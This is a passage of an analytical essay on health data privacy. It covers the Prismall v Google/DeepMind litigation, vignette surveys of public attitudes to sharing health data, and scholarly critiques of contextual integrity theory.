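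The Court of Appeal limited its ruling. The judges said that patients will normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in identifiable medical notes, and that patients who publicise part of their treatment do not necessarily lose it for the rest. Google had pointed to two patients who gave newspaper interviews, one of them Prismall, who had spoken about his liver transplant to encourage organ donation. The judges called this argument "not an attractive one". They also noted that both sides accepted that individual patients might bring successful claims, subject to time limits. Those limits could now be a serious obstacle, because the transfer was made in 2015.

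The judges doubted that narrowing the group would have saved the action. Prismall proposed including only people whose data showed a hospital visit, but that would still cover someone who had published everything about her visit, and excluding everyone who had done so would be very difficult. Both sides appeared to agree that the High Court's reasons did not apply to people who were in the group because of X-rays or blood tests, but Prismall's lawyers did not ask to continue the action for those people alone. The ICLR law-report index entry for *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* lists no further appeal.

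### Why the regulator and the courts disagreed

The Commissioner, Linklaters and the courts all considered what a patient could reasonably expect, but they had different kinds of patient in mind and used the answer to decide different questions.

| Who decided | Question to settle | Patient imagined | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner, 2017 | Did the trust comply with data protection law? | An ordinary patient with little contact with the trust | She would not expect the transfer |
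| Linklaters, 2018 | Did the trust breach its duty of confidence? | A bus passenger, asked about testing in general | He would expect testing |
| High Court and Court of Appeal, 2023 and 2024 | Could all 1.6 million people have a claim against Google and DeepMind? | The member of the group with the weakest claim | She has no reasonable expectation of privacy |

Commissioner Denham and the courts both imagined someone who had barely used the hospital, but drew opposite conclusions. Denham thought slight contact made the transfer more surprising, because a person who once had an X-ray has no reason to connect herself with a kidney app. The courts thought it meant the record might contain almost nothing worth protecting. Both points are reasonable, but Denham was assessing how the trust behaved, while the courts were assessing how much one person lost.

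A regulator can judge a practice as a whole and tell a hospital to change it even if some patients were unaffected, but a court that awards damages has to identify a wrong to each person who receives them. *Prismall* therefore did not reverse the Commissioner's finding, nor did it rule that patients should have expected the transfer. The trust had to reform its procedures, but the group action ended without compensation for the patients affected.

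Because the case ended at the first stage, the courts also never examined whether DeepMind needed so much data. Mourby, drawing on work by Hodson and the researcher Julia Powles, notes that, by the trust's own account, kidney injury affects about one in six patients. She asks whether the trust could have selected the relevant records before sending them, or let DeepMind analyse them without moving them. The trust began its formal assessment of the privacy risks about a week after signing the agreement, and Linklaters later called the result "relatively thin". The trust also did not use a procedure under the National Health Service Act 2006 that permits some sharing of confidential records without consent.

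### Would a presumption of privacy have helped?

To remedy this, Mourby proposes a presumption of privacy in secondary uses of identifiable patient records. She hopes it would lead hospitals to prepare a justification before sharing the data, instead of looking for reasons why patients' rights might not apply.

Her presumption is stronger than the Court of Appeal's statement that patients "normally" have a reasonable expectation of privacy. That statement is a starting point, which a judge can depart from after weighing the circumstances, even imagined ones, whereas a presumption stands until somebody offers evidence against it. In *Prismall*, Google would have needed evidence that some patients had no privacy left to lose. Two newspaper interviews would probably not have been enough, since publicising part of a medical history does not expose all of it. The group would still have had to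 pass the threshold of seriousness and show that everyone deserved the same minimum sum, so the claim might have lasted longer and still failed.

In the Home Office case, the presumption would have helped only if judges were strict about what evidence could rebut it. The government could have argued that its warning to patients was enough. Mourby would accept only clear evidence that the information had no bearing on the patients' private lives, which a warning does not provide. Under her standard, the government would have had to defend the debt reports on their merits. It might still have won, because the court found them justified in the alternative, and Mourby accepts that public-interest grounds could exist.

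*Bloomberg* remains the main legal obstacle. Mourby distinguishes medical records from the criminal investigation in that case, and also argues that the Supreme Court applied a presumption without calling it one. The judges referred to a "legitimate starting point" or "general rule", then considered whether Bloomberg had successfully challenged it. She concedes that the challenge consisted of legal arguments, whereas the presumption she wants could be rebutted with factual evidence. Her distinction between the two kinds of information is probably more useful in a lower court, which could rely on it without contradicting the Supreme Court.

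She also has support from the European Court of Human Rights. In *Halford*, *Peck* and *Perry*, the UK government argued that Article 8 did not apply because the person had no reasonable expectation of privacy, and it lost on that point each time. In 2015, the Supreme Court judge Lord Kerr warned against letting the test alone decide whether the right applies. English courts still treat the test as a condition that claimants must meet.

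### The same transfers under contextual integrity

A presumption would bring more cases to the stage of justification, but it does not say what a good justification looks like. Contextual integrity offers a way to work that out. Winter and Davidson (2019), in *Big data governance of personal health information and challenges to contextual integrity*, applied the theory to the Royal Free case, using public documents and press reports. They organised their study around five features of data governance, such as who has a stake in the data and who benefits from it, instead of Nissenbaum's five parameters. The facts they gathered, together with the court's, fit the parameters easily:

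| Parameter | Ordinary hospital care | Transfer to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Patients and the staff treating them | The trust |
| Recipient | Clinicians and the staff who support them | A technology company owned by Google |
| Data subject | The patient under treatment | About 1.6 million people, most of whom would never develop a kidney injury |
| Information type | What staff need to treat the patient | Up to four years of admissions, tests, diagnoses and notes, with names |
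| Transmission principle | In confidence, for the patient's care | By contract, without patients' knowledge, for Streams and possibly other tools |

The recipient and the transmission principle clearly depart from entrenched norms, so the transfer counts as a presumptive violation. The trust replied that DeepMind was only a data processor, a contractor that follows the hospital's instructions, and hospitals have long used contractors. Winter and Davidson were not persuaded, because DeepMind had interests of its own, including building general AI tools and keeping the intellectual property in them. They concluded that the records had moved to a new setting with different values.

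The next question is whether the new flow was better than the old one. Streams served the central purpose of health care, and the large number of records can reasonably be defended. The app looked for changes in creatinine over time, so it needed earlier blood results for every patient who arrived, and nobody could know in advance who that would be. A working app would therefore need many people's histories, but this does not explain why DeepMind needed them in October 2015, sixteen months before the app went live, when it was still testing with invented patients. Google's witness said that the company had expected to finish sooner. On this evidence, an analyst could approve of the app and still object to the timing and breadth of the transfer, and to the failure to inform patients.

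Winter and Davidson reached a similar view. They did not want to prohibit the flow, given its possible benefits, so they looked at whether the later safeguards repaired the violation. DeepMind set up a panel of independent reviewers, published a revised agreement and promised a tamper-resistant log of how it used the data. The trust put an opt-out form on its website but did not tell patients about it individually. Winter and Davidson judged that these measures only partly resolved the violation, and doubted that a company could credibly audit itself. Later court evidence that Streams did not use AI seems to weaken their concern about AI, although the wider terms of the agreement gave them good reason to raise it.

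This verdict is close to the Commissioner's and does not depend on finding a typical patient. The woman who posts about her bruised leg shares that information with her friends on her own terms. When the hospital sends it to DeepMind, the sender, the recipient and the conditions are all different, so her post does not make the transfer appropriate. Her loss may still be too slight for a court to compensate, and contextual integrity does not cover damages.

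The theory also leads to a different view of the warning to overseas patients from the Court of Appeal's. A warning changes the condition under which the information is shared, but information about the debt still moves from health care to immigration control. Hospitals that charge for treatment normally chase unpaid bills, and few people would object if they told a debt collector. Using the debt to decide who may cross a border serves a different purpose. An analyst would also have to ask whether this use keeps patients away from treatment, a danger that Nissenbaum stresses, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Z v Finland*. A clear warning could make this worse, because a pregnant woman who has read it knows what to expect and may stay away from the hospital.

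## Do people's expectations about health data depend on context?

In the NHS cases, judges and auditors decided what patients could expect largely by considering a hypothetical patient. Social scientists have asked people directly what they expect, often with questions based on Nissenbaum's five parameters. If the answers change with the recipient or the purpose, there is no single answer to whether people expect their health records to stay private.

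### How a vignette survey works

In a vignette survey, people rate short scenarios whose details the researcher varies systematically. To learn what matters to people about the depressed patient's note, a researcher might vary who receives it (a psychiatrist, a university researcher or an employer) and whether the patient agreed or was never asked. This gives six scenarios, and each respondent rates one or more, chosen at random.

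Because participants are randomly assigned to scenarios, those who read about an employer should resemble those who read about a psychiatrist in age, health and general suspicion. Each recipient also appears equally often with and without consent. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the recipient caused the difference. The researcher can then check whether consent matters more for one recipient than for another.

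Nissenbaum's slides include a survey template in which respondents rate, from −100 to +100, how acceptable it is for a given sender to share a given person's information with a given recipient under a given condition.

An ordinary questionnaire that asks "How sensitive is your medical history?" doesn't specify who would receive the information or how they would use it, and people fill in these details themselves. One respondent pictures her doctor and another pictures his boss, so their answers differ even if they would agree about both cases. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, tested whether this had distorted earlier research. They asked 569 people how well a series of scenarios met their privacy expectations, while varying who received the information and how the recipient used it. Ratings of supposedly sensitive information depended heavily on both, so sensitivity alone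 could not explain people's judgements.

The same study tested the privacy scholar Alan Westin's classification of the public into fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned. The classification had lent support to notice and choice, since people with different preferences can each choose for themselves. But ratings differed little between the groups, and even the "unconcerned" judged, on average, that the scenarios did not meet their expectations.

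Martin and Nissenbaum also used the results to explain the "privacy paradox", in which people tell pollsters they care about privacy but then share their data to get a loyalty card. They argue that people answering a poll are thinking about privacy in general, while shoppers are responding to a particular shop and a particular use of their data.

The method can isolate the effects of only those details that the researcher varies, and it cannot separate the effects of two details that always change together. Respondents also judge imaginary cases, and may act differently at a real reception desk. A larger sample reduces random error but does not fix these problems. In an earlier project on mobile devices, for instance, Kirsten Martin collected 77,480 ratings from 1,915 people, but these were also ratings of imaginary cases.

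### Doctors, shops and employers

A doctor treating depression could learn a lot from a patient's phone, which can record how the patient sleeps, where they go and how often they call people. Nicholas, Shilton and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Data Type and Recipient in Individuals’ Perspectives*, asked 211 people how they would feel about an app that shared such data. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with symptoms of depression, anxiety, both and neither. Participants answered for six kinds of data and three recipients, and the table gives the percentage who were comfortable with each combination.

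| Data | Their doctor | Electronic health record | Family members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 89.1 | 86.7 | 64.0 |
| Mood | 82.0 | 71.6 | 51.2 |
| Physical activity | 76.8 | 72.0 | 51.7 |
| Social activity | 73.0 | 61.1 | 55.0 |
| Calls and texts (number made or sent) | 64.0 | 52.1 | 54.5 |
| Location | 57.8 | 49.8 | 46.0 |

Mood is very intimate information, yet more people would share it with their doctor than would share their location with them, probably because doctors already ask about mood. People were also less comfortable sharing data with the health record than with their doctor, although both belong to health care. Nicholas and colleagues suggest that people trust a person they know more than a system that unknown staff can open. The patient whose therapy notes ended up in a widely shared NHS record probably felt the same way.

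The percentages probably overstate comfort in the wider population. All the participants had already joined a study that collected data from their phones, and the researchers counted "It wouldn't matter to me" as comfort.

*Contextual Acceptance of COVID-19 Mitigation Mobile Apps in the United States* (Feng, Stenger and Zhang, 2024) reports a vignette survey of 674 Americans, run in February 2023. The survey combined three kinds of information (a test result, a vaccination record, and a phone's record of contact with infected people) with ten recipients and two purposes to make 60 scenarios, and each respondent rated ten. Respondents found sharing acceptable or somewhat acceptable in 61.5 per cent of cases.

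The recipient mattered most. The researchers reported its effect as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a more accepting answer for one recipient with the odds for a baseline, an essential shop such as a grocery. The last column below converts each ratio into the percentage chance that someone would accept sharing with that recipient if they were equally likely to accept or refuse sharing with the grocery.

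| Recipient | Odds ratio | Chance that this person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Health care provider | 146.36 | 99% |
| Airline, international flight | 16.03 | 94% |
| Airline, domestic flight | 11.34 | 92% |
| Employer | 10.94 | 92% |
| Long-distance train or bus | 5.87 | 85% |
| Large public venue | 4.13 | 81% |
| Local public transport | 3.12 | 76% |
| Restaurant or bar | 1.32 (no clear difference) | 57% |
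| Non-essential shop | 0.35 | 26% |

An odds ratio of 146 seems very large given that 81.9 per cent of respondents accepted sharing with health care providers. The ratio estimates how one person's answer shifts when the recipient changes. The shift across the whole group is much smaller because many people would accept or refuse almost any recipient.

According to the paper's abstract, acceptance depended on the type of data, the recipient and the purpose. But for sharing, only the recipient had a clear effect by itself. Data type mattered in some combinations. For example, the odds ratio for health care providers fell from 146 to 28 when the information was the record of contacts, which several respondents thought was inaccurate or no longer useful. The test of purpose was weak because the model compared "public health" with a single category that combined every other reason, from boarding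 a plane to entering a shop.

About 70 per cent accepted sharing with an employer, the recipient in the standard example of a medical privacy breach. But in these scenarios the employee sends the information herself, and it concerns an infection she might pass to colleagues, whereas a doctor who tells an employer about a patient's depression protects nobody at work. The survey therefore doesn't show that people accept employers as recipients of health information in general.

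Respondents were much less willing to let recipients keep the data. They called this unacceptable in 43.7 per cent of cases and acceptable only for a limited time in another 44.7 per cent. Even when the recipient was a health care provider, only 37.1 per cent accepted storage without a time limit. For a clinic, patients' willingness to be recorded is therefore weak evidence that they would accept permanent storage. The odds ratios for this question are less reliable than the percentages, because some have implausibly narrow margins of error for a sample of this size.

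### What people say when they can explain

Vignette surveys show which details change people's judgements, but the researcher chooses the details, whereas participants in a focus group can bring up others. For *Governing Health Data Across Changing Contexts*, Shah, Viberg-Johannsson and colleagues held discussions in 2019 with 32 people in England, 22 in Iceland and 17 in Sweden. The discussions followed a fictional person's health data as it moved from a clinic or an app to researchers, governments and companies.

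Many participants cared most about the purpose of sharing their data. They did not object to sharing if it might save lives or produce something that made people feel better, but they did not think a recipient's financial gain was a good enough reason by itself. They wanted to be told even about good uses. One Swedish woman said that if others used her data without telling her, even in a form that could not identify her, "they still use me". Some wanted to consent to each use, and others said being informed would be enough.

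The English groups talked a lot about fairness. Several people objected that companies would profit from NHS data while the public got nothing, and some would have accepted commercial use if the gains went back to the health service. Neither Nicholas nor Feng varied who benefited, so their surveys could not have detected this concern. This concern matches Nissenbaum's second layer of evaluation, which covers how a flow distributes burdens and benefits.

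Participants in Iceland spoke warmly of deCODE genetics, a company that invites Icelanders to take part in genetic studies. They thought the research useful and knew that people had consented. Some Icelandic participants saw a moral duty to let researchers reuse medical records. The Swedish groups were more hesitant about companies. These contrasts can only suggest national differences, because the study had few participants and most of the English ones were university graduates. The researchers also looked mainly for what the groups had in common.

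The discussions also showed that trust depends heavily on guesswork. A woman in an English village assumed that rules would stop a GP from giving her data away, and that the same protection applied wherever the data went next. Others were surprised to learn how many data sources companies could link. Someone in Oxford wanted to know whether a technology company could keep hospital data to develop its own future software.

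### Before and during the pandemic

In July 2019, a team in Germany surveyed 1,401 people about sharing data for public or private benefit. One of the public benefits was containing an infectious disease. When COVID-19 arrived, Gerdon, Nissenbaum and colleagues repeated the survey to see what had changed (*Individual acceptance of using health data for private and public benefit*, 2021).

Each respondent rated the acceptability of one of twelve scenarios on a five-point scale. The scenarios varied the type of data (health, location or energy use), the recipient (a company or a public authority) and the purpose (personal recommendations or a public benefit). Everything else stayed the same, including a promise that the data were anonymous, safe and shared with consent. In 2019, respondents found scenarios with health data less acceptable than those with location or energy data. Among the health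 scenarios, they found sending data to a public authority to contain disease the least acceptable, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic made that use important.

The team ran the survey again in spring 2020 with three samples: 970 new people from the same online panel, 627 of the original respondents, who saw the same scenario again, and 801 people from a panel recruited by telephone. Acceptance of using health data had risen, mainly because fewer people chose "not acceptable". Acceptance of other uses had fallen slightly.

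To estimate how much of this was due to the pandemic, the researchers compared the change for health data with the change for the other data. This assumes the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. Both changes were significant in the main statistical tests, but neither was in a more cautious version. The rise is therefore plausible and fits the theory, but the evidence for its size is modest.

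Penn LDI's *U.S. Public Skeptical of Sharing Digital Data for COVID-19 Control* reports that most of the 3,547 American adults surveyed in July 2020 did not look favourably on using their digital data for public health, even in the middle of the pandemic. Respondents rated nine scenarios involving sources such as social media and "smart" thermometers.

Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, surveyed 1,682 people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom in December 2022, and 1,795 in May 2023. Overall, respondents accepted the use of health data more than that of location, energy use or social media data, although British respondents rated health and energy data about equally.

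Health data went from the least accepted type in the 2019 survey to the most accepted in the later one, but the scenarios had changed too. The 2019 survey was about data from smartphones, while the later one was about patient records without names or addresses, with researchers among the recipients. Comparing the two surveys therefore can't separate the effect of time, including the pandemic, from the effect of wording.

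### Where people differ

Across these studies, people tend to be most willing to share health data with those who treat them, and to accept sharing for a good purpose more readily than for profit. Many accept one flow of information but reject another flow of the same information.

Opposition to companies is less consistent than the focus groups suggest. In a 2019 survey, Germans often rated a company as highly as a public authority, or higher. In Gerdon's later survey, respondents hardly distinguished between researchers at an internet company and researchers at a university. Both surveys described careful handling of the data, and in the later one every recipient had a public purpose. People may object less to companies themselves than to the resale and private profit they associate with companies.

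The evidence on consent is also mixed. A review that Gerdon cites found that people preferred opting in to the use of their health data for research. Gerdon's own respondents liked opt-in and opt-out systems about equally, and liked both slightly better than a system that combined an opt-out with an ethics committee ruling on each request. This counts against the argument that expert oversight can replace individual choice, though people might trust a real committee more than a short description of one.

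Germans were less willing than respondents in the other two countries to accept data use by public agencies. Gerdon asked whether people in more individualist countries would want more control over their data and found no consistent pattern. The United Kingdom scores highest of the three on a standard index of individualism, but its respondents were the most accepting overall. Between the two survey waves, British acceptance of using health data fell for companies and rose for universities.

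Studies give mixed support to Martin and Nissenbaum's claim that context matters far more than who is answering. Nicholas and colleagues found no effect of age, depression or anxiety. But in the COVID app survey, the odds of giving a more accepting answer were almost five times as high for self-described liberals as for moderates, and more than ten times as high for vaccinated people as for unvaccinated people. In Gerdon's survey, general privacy concerns and trust in the recipient still predicted answers after allowing for context. People seem to agree most about ordinary commercial uses and to disagree more when the use itself is politically contested.

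### Can a survey average serve as a norm?

An average rating doesn't show whether people agree. A mean of 3 on a five-point scale could come from lukewarm respondents who all chose 3, or from a split public with no shared norm, where half chose 1 and half chose 5. Agreement across groups is better evidence of a norm than a high score, so Martin and Nissenbaum's finding that even people unconcerned about privacy objected is more useful than the average rating.

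Relying on majority opinion can also override the people who bear the risk. Of the 211 people in the smartphone study, 173 were comfortable sharing their mood with their doctor. A clinic could take that as permission to collect it from everyone, even though about one person in five was not comfortable. An average also counts every answer equally, but a leaked record harms someone with HIV or a psychiatric diagnosis far more than someone who once had a sprained ankle. To find out whether such patients accept a practice, a hospital needs to survey them separately.

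Surveys may miss the people with the most to fear from sharing their health data. Online panels consist of volunteers willing to answer questions about themselves for small payments. Studies that recruit in clinics miss patients who stopped coming, like the man who gave up treatment for his heart condition after his therapy details reached a cardiac nurse. These omissions probably make the public look more accepting of data sharing than it is.

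When people disagree about a flow of health data, it is sometimes better to change the flow. If most patients want their doctor to see their mood data and some do not, the clinic can ask each patient, so neither group has to live by the other's preference. Asking each person doesn't work for every use. Disease reporting, for example, may fail if too many people decline.

### Low expectations that come from experience

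People may also raise no objection because they have given up. Shen, Sequeira and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Privacy Perspectives on Health Information Exchange in a Mental Health Context*, interviewed 14 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Toronto about the electronic sharing of their records. Most were not very worried by news of hackers and lost computers because they thought such breaches were inevitable. One called them "something you just have to get used to". The patients knew little about their legal rights, supported sharing for care and research, and seldom discussed the risks. Shen and colleagues suspect that fatalism had reduced their sense of risk.

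Direct experience of privacy lapses, by contrast, made people concerned, and they could say exactly why. One patient's insurer had sent a complete medical history to the president of the company where the patient was an executive. The president then tried to force the patient out, and the patient won the resulting court case. Others had seen files left in the open or heard staff discussing patients in waiting rooms.

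Patients can report little concern because their hospital has always protected their data or because they no longer believe that any hospital will. If a policy-maker treats both groups as satisfied, the worst-run hospitals could end up with the weakest standards, which is a version of the circularity problem in the reasonable-expectations test. Survey wording can make this worse, since a resigned patient who reads that a hospital has lost her records might say that this meets her expectations only because she had predicted it.

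A better survey would ask both how likely each scenario is and how acceptable it would be. Resigned and contented patients might both rate a practice very likely, but the resigned ones would call it unacceptable. The surveys by Feng and Gerdon asked only about acceptability or appropriateness, which avoids the worst confusion between what people predict and what they approve of. Even so, people who have lived with a bad practice for years may come to call it acceptable. Shen and colleagues want patients to help establish the norms through deliberation, where they could learn that a breach was avoidable before saying what they will tolerate.

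### Opinion and legitimacy

Nissenbaum's slides present surveys as one of several ways to discover whether a norm exists. Judging whether the norm is legitimate is a separate step with three layers, and the preferences of the people affected appear only in the first, alongside their interests. Gerdon likewise calls a poll taken at one moment one element in judging a data use, along with the law and the values at stake.

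The German survey of 2019 shows why average ratings should be kept separate from norms. Of the uses of health data it covered, respondents gave the lowest rating to the one that would help a public authority contain an infectious disease. If the average rating had been the norm, the authority should have done without the data in 2019, then used it a few months later because public opinion had changed. Nissenbaum's argument for disease reporting depends on the purposes of health care, so it would have been as strong in 2019 as in 2020, provided that people still came forward for tests.

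Public opinion affects that last condition, because people who resent a reporting rule may avoid the clinic. A health authority therefore has a practical reason to survey the people it depends on, even if it does not intend to let the majority decide.

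## Would two careful people applying contextual integrity reach the same answer?

If a health authority does not let the majority decide whether a data flow is legitimate, someone else has to. Under contextual integrity that person is the analyst, and critics have argued for years that the answer depends on which analyst a hospital asks. If two conscientious people can follow the same nine steps for the same hospital and disagree, patients cannot know what the standard protects and the hospital cannot know what to change.

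### Where judgement enters the steps

The legal scholar Michael Birnhack wrote in a 2011 review of Nissenbaum's book, in a passage Diamantis quotes, that the steps seem neutral but many of them call for value judgements, which depend on "the eyes of the beholder". The sociologist Rule took the objection further in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents* (2019), arguing that conscientious analysts with the same facts would not necessarily reach the same conclusion. The evaluation relies on words such as justice, fairness and democracy, and people who understand these words still disagree about what they require.

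Two analysts can understand contextual integrity correctly and still reach different answers. Suppose a hospital sells access to its diabetes records and spends the money on a new clinic. One analyst calls this fair because diabetic patients as a group gain from it, while the other calls it unfair because the patients who bear the risk of a leak may not be the ones who use the clinic.

Rule also doubted that an analyst could derive how a society ought to work from how it does work. According to Prégent, Rule thought the results would be closer to "friendly persuasion" than to unique right answers. Even if he is right, the steps can be useful, because an argument is easier to check when it names the sender, the recipient and the conditions. But Nissenbaum promised "rigorous, substantive" guidance in her 2010 book, which is more than well-organised persuasion.

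The law professor Neil Richards is harsher, and in a 2021 book he calls contextual integrity a "theory of creepy" that people can manipulate. The label suggests that the theory mostly tracks unease, which a company can reduce by getting people used to a practice.

Computer scientists mostly avoid these disagreements by stopping before the evaluation. In 2017, Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum reviewed how computer scientists had applied the theory. None of the papers built its technical work on the evaluative half, and, as Diamantis reports, none dissented from it. This makes sense because a program that checks a hospital's disclosures only needs rules that somebody has already settled. Two programmers who work from the American rule on psychotherapy notes should agree about most entries in a log. The theory is most predictable where a statute or professional code has already fixed the norm,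 but the hospital needs the theory least in those cases.

### Borrowing norms from another context

Prégent argues that analysts can make mistakes earlier, while working out which norms apply. Her main example is web search. In the 2010 book, Nissenbaum asked whether search companies may monitor and record what people look up. She compared searching the web to using a library, where people also look for information and librarians keep borrowers' records strictly confidential. She concluded that searches should be similarly confidential.

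Prégent calls this the problem of invalid comparison. In Nissenbaum's theory, a norm gets its authority from the history and purposes of the context in which it developed. Confidentiality suits libraries because of what libraries are for, so an analyst who applies that norm to the web does so without its justification. Prégent does not object to comparisons within a single context. A library can judge electronic loan records by the norms for paper ones, and a clinic can judge a doctor's virtual assistant by the norms it followed before it introduced the assistant.

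The choice of comparison can also decide the result. Nissenbaum chose libraries because both they and the web are public stores of knowledge. Prégent replies that newspapers, magazines and the Yellow Pages are too, and that their norms favour open access, so tracking searches would not depart from them. These examples are weaker than the general point, because the fact that a magazine's articles are public does not entitle its publisher to reveal who reads them. A shop with a loyalty card would be a better rival to the library, because it records what each customer looks for and buys.

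Nissenbaum's defenders can reply that the web is not a context. In passages that Diamantis collects, Nissenbaum says that a bank's customers can reasonably expect the same rules online, by phone and in a branch, and denies that social networks form a new context. On this view, a woman who looks up her symptoms is doing research whether she uses a search engine or a library, so an analyst who compares the two stays within one context. The reply works if everyone agrees that she is doing research, but if the search company says she is shopping, the analysts still have to settle which context she is in.

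Two careful people who agree on the context may still reach different answers, because the context may contain conflicting norms. The Library Bill of Rights, a code for librarians, promises readers confidentiality. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA Patriot Act allowed the government to obtain library records. Nissenbaum treated the librarians' code as the norm that should prevail, but Prégent thinks an analyst more worried about security could have chosen the statute and approved of the government's access. She calls this the problem of the prevailing norm.

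Nissenbaum favors the norm that best serves the purposes of the context. This test counts against the statute, because catching terrorists is not a purpose of libraries. An analyst who gives security enough weight among the general values could still prefer it. Prégent's worry applies both to honest analysts who disagree and to dishonest ones who choose the comparison and the norm that give them the answer they want.

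### Technologies that change the values too

Prégent concludes more broadly that the theory cannot assess "socially disruptive technologies" when they arrive. These technologies fundamentally change people's norms and values, and her examples include civil aviation, the World Wide Web and the contraceptive pill. The old norms no longer fit what people do, and the new ones have not settled. Nissenbaum would let the analyst skip the comparison and go straight to the evaluation, but Prégent argues that the technology has unsettled the context's values as well. An analyst can therefore judge it only after new norms and values have become established, by which time people may have got used to whatever was wrong with it.

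Prégent's argument seems too strong for health care, whose main purposes have survived many inventions. The pill changed a lot outside the clinic, but an analyst in 1960 could still have asked whether young women would avoid a doctor who told their parents about it. The argument is more convincing for activities that a technology creates, because these have no older purposes to appeal to.

To keep the theory within its limits, Prégent proposes treating the context as a fixed parameter. Analysts could then never compare practices from different contexts, and would have to admit that they cannot use the theory on some technologies. But she acknowledges that she has no clear threshold for when a technology counts as disruptive. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether her exception applies, which is much the same problem she found in the theory.

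### A patient and an app company in court

Diamantis asks what would happen if the law adopted contextual integrity and a neutral judge had to apply it to a dispute between a company and an individual. Suppose the depressed patient starts recording her mood every evening in a free app that her doctor mentioned. The company that runs the app sends her entries to an advertising firm, which shows her advertisements for sleeping aids on her worst evenings. She sues, and the two sides describe the same flow in different ways:

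| | The patient | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Health care | Consumer services |
| Her role | A patient managing an illness | A customer using a free product |
| Closest familiar practice | A symptom diary for her doctor | A personality quiz on a website |
| Entrenched norm | Only people who treat her see the entries | Free services share data with advertisers |
| First assessment | Presumptive violation | No departure from the norm |

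Neither description is dishonest. The app asks the kind of questions a psychiatrist asks, and she heard about it in a consulting room. But the company employs no clinicians, and it tells users in its terms that it does not give medical advice. Diamantis argues that everyone who takes part in a context helps to create it, so the theory does not entitle a judge to adopt the patient's description just because the data are hers. He expects Google to make a similar argument about search, by describing its users as consumers of its services or as the product it offers to advertisers. Advertisers and website owners would have their own descriptions, and he thinks all of them could be accurate in a sense.

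Winning the argument about context might also hurt the patient. If the mood app belongs to health care, the company could claim that it may pass her entries to other people who treat her without asking her, as English doctors do. Diamantis makes a similar point about web searches. He had to hand over his driver's licence when he took his son to get a library card, so if searching the web is like using a library, Google could demand identification before anyone runs a search.

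The library-card example is weaker than it seems, because libraries check identity largely to get their books back, and search engines don't lend anything. An analyst can apply a norm from one context to another only where the reason for it also holds. This restriction is sensible, but it requires another judgement for each comparison.

If the judge goes on to the evaluation, the company can argue that advertising pays for an app that helps people who cannot afford a therapist. Nissenbaum suggests equal access as one of the values of health care. The patient can answer that the advertisements exploit her illness, and that she will record her moods less honestly if she knows who receives them. Diamantis complains that the theory offers a long list of values without defining or ranking them. He overlooks that Nissenbaum uses a context's purposes to settle conflicts between general values. In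 this case, though, both sides can appeal to the purposes of health care.

Most careful judges would probably still side with the patient. The company could show advertisements without telling anyone how she felt on a particular evening, so its argument about access does not support this flow. The outcome would be less certain if the company sold only monthly averages for all its users, or used her entries to decide which of its own paid courses to offer her. Diamantis exaggerates in concluding that few if any cases would be easy under the theory, since a doctor who sells a patient's diagnosis to her employer is in the wrong on any plausible ranking of values.

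His main concern is who would win the difficult cases. Vague standards tend to favour the side with better lawyers, and most of the experts who can trace a complicated flow of data will work for whoever pays most. Companies can also take the same position in one court after another, while patients sue separately and want different things. The company also designed the app, so it has already influenced how an outsider will see it. A judge who wants evidence of what both sides expected may find only the privacy policy. Contextual integrity would then bring notice, which Nissenbaum had rejected as a standard, back into the case.

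If the judge rules for the company, people may come to expect apps to share their moods, and the practice could become a norm through the one-way ratchet Diamantis describes. He doubts that precedent would help, because Nissenbaum wants analysts to decide case by case within particular contexts. A ruling about a mood app might therefore offer little guidance about a sleep tracker.

English experience suggests that he is too pessimistic about precedent. The reasonable-expectations test is also open-ended, yet since *Campbell* judges have built up a list of relevant circumstances and a general rule for people under criminal investigation. Courts could develop contextual integrity in the same way. But patients can lose under an open-ended test, as W, X, Y and Z did over their unpaid hospital bills.

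### People whom the norms overlook

Two careful people can also agree and both be wrong, because they relied on the same norms and those norms suit people like them. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte raised this objection in 2020, arguing that privileged people usually have the most say in setting norms and that an analysis that starts from those norms can miss the concerns of vulnerable people. In their view, contextual integrity assumes that a violation affects everyone in a context equally.

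Suppose the pharmacists in a small town always read out a customer's name and medicine at the counter, to avoid handing over the wrong packet. Most customers are collecting antibiotics or blood-pressure tablets and are glad of the check. But if a man collects HIV medication with a neighbour behind him in the queue, the custom may give him a reason to stop taking it. A survey of customers would probably show strong support for the custom, and two analysts would both record it as an entrenched norm.

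Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, reply that McDonald and Forte's objection applies mainly to the descriptive half of the theory. In the evaluative half, an analyst examines how a practice affects equality, fairness and power, and so should discover that the custom harms some people much more than others. They recommend combining contextual integrity with critical theories such as intersectionality, which examines how disadvantages like poverty and racism compound each other.

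This is a good answer if the analyst evaluates the custom and thinks of the man in the queue. But van de Poel warned that old customs like this one could escape evaluation. Even an analyst who evaluates it may not think of HIV, since the theory has no step for finding out who is most at risk.

*The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) summarises a symposium of researchers who use contextual integrity, where several speakers addressed how little the theory accounts for power. Gianclaudio Malgieri of Leiden University proposed adding parameters to measure how vulnerable people are. He suggested that the greater the imbalance of power, the more readily an analyst should count someone as vulnerable. He also recognised that the word "vulnerable" loses its force if it applies to everyone.

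### Can a better method produce agreement?

Nissenbaum conceded in 2019 that some new flows have no older norm to compare them with, but said that contextual integrity "fares no worse" than other accounts of privacy in which social norms play a role. She argued separately that accounts of privacy as secrecy or control, which do not need norms to define privacy, also require judgments about harm, injustice and autonomy, as hers does. Nobody claims an absolute right to secrecy or control over all data, so defenders of these accounts have to weigh such considerations to explain why some claims deserve protection and others do not.

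Her argument is sound for philosophers but less helpful to a judge, because a legislature can do the weighing once and then give courts a simple rule, such as a ban on disclosure without a signature. Nissenbaum could say that supporters of contextual integrity can also use it to write rules and leave courts to apply them. Regulators would then do most of the disputed evaluation before any patient had to sue.

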